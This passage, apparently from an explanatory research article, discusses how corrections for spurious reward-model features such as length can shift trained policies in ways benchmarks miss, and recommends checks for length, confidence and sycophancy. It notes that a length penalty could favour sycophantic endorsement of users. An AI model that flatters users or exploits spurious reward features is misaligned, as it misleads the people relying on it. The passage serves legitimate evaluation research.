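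Doubling every reward leaves a benchmark's rankings unchanged, but in training it has the same effect as halving the penalty for drift. A length correction usually alters the spread of the rewards, so it can change how far training moves the policy even when benchmark accuracy stays the same.

The main theorem shows that a fixed test can't guarantee the outcome, but such tests can still be informative. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised policies against them. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with that of PPO training. The proof also requires that the test responses differ from those the starting model would write. If the test responses come from the starting model, an evaluator can estimate the outcome without training anything, by giving more weight to the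 responses that training would make more common. The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours responses that the starting model rarely writes.

### What evidence would be enough

Lamparth and colleagues prove that an evaluator can identify the outcome by measuring true quality and every spurious feature on responses from both trained policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions of the outcomes, which use those measurements. In practice, nobody has a complete list of spurious features, and a developer with a measure of true quality could train on it directly. The researchers accept that even a thorough evaluation can show only that no substitution occurred among the features it measured.

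They recommend running best-of-N selection or a short training run with at least two starting models from different families. The developer should then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy, as well as the spread of the rewards before and after correction. If quality falls, repeating the run with part of the correction can help find the cause. If quality improves at partial strength, that suggests the correction was too large. If quality falls at every strength, the correction may have removed something useful.

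Sycophancy is on the list because sycophantic answers can be shorter than honest ones. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and posts. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement, although the link between length and endorsement is an observed association, and sycophancy didn't rise significantly in the training experiment.

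They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in rewards and preference training, and found none with enough evidence to establish successful mitigation. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of those the evidence comes from the within-prompt re-test rather than the original papers. Twelve more reported better results from trained or selected responses, but not the full set of other features. This group includes Odin, FiMi-RM and the methods based on rewritten pairs and response-conditioned training. The remaining thirteen, including SimPO and DIR, didn't measure or isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's responses.

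Most of these studies weren't designed to meet the standard that Lamparth and colleagues later proposed, so the count is not an estimate of how often corrections fail. A few tracked length or refusals, but none measured the trained policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment.
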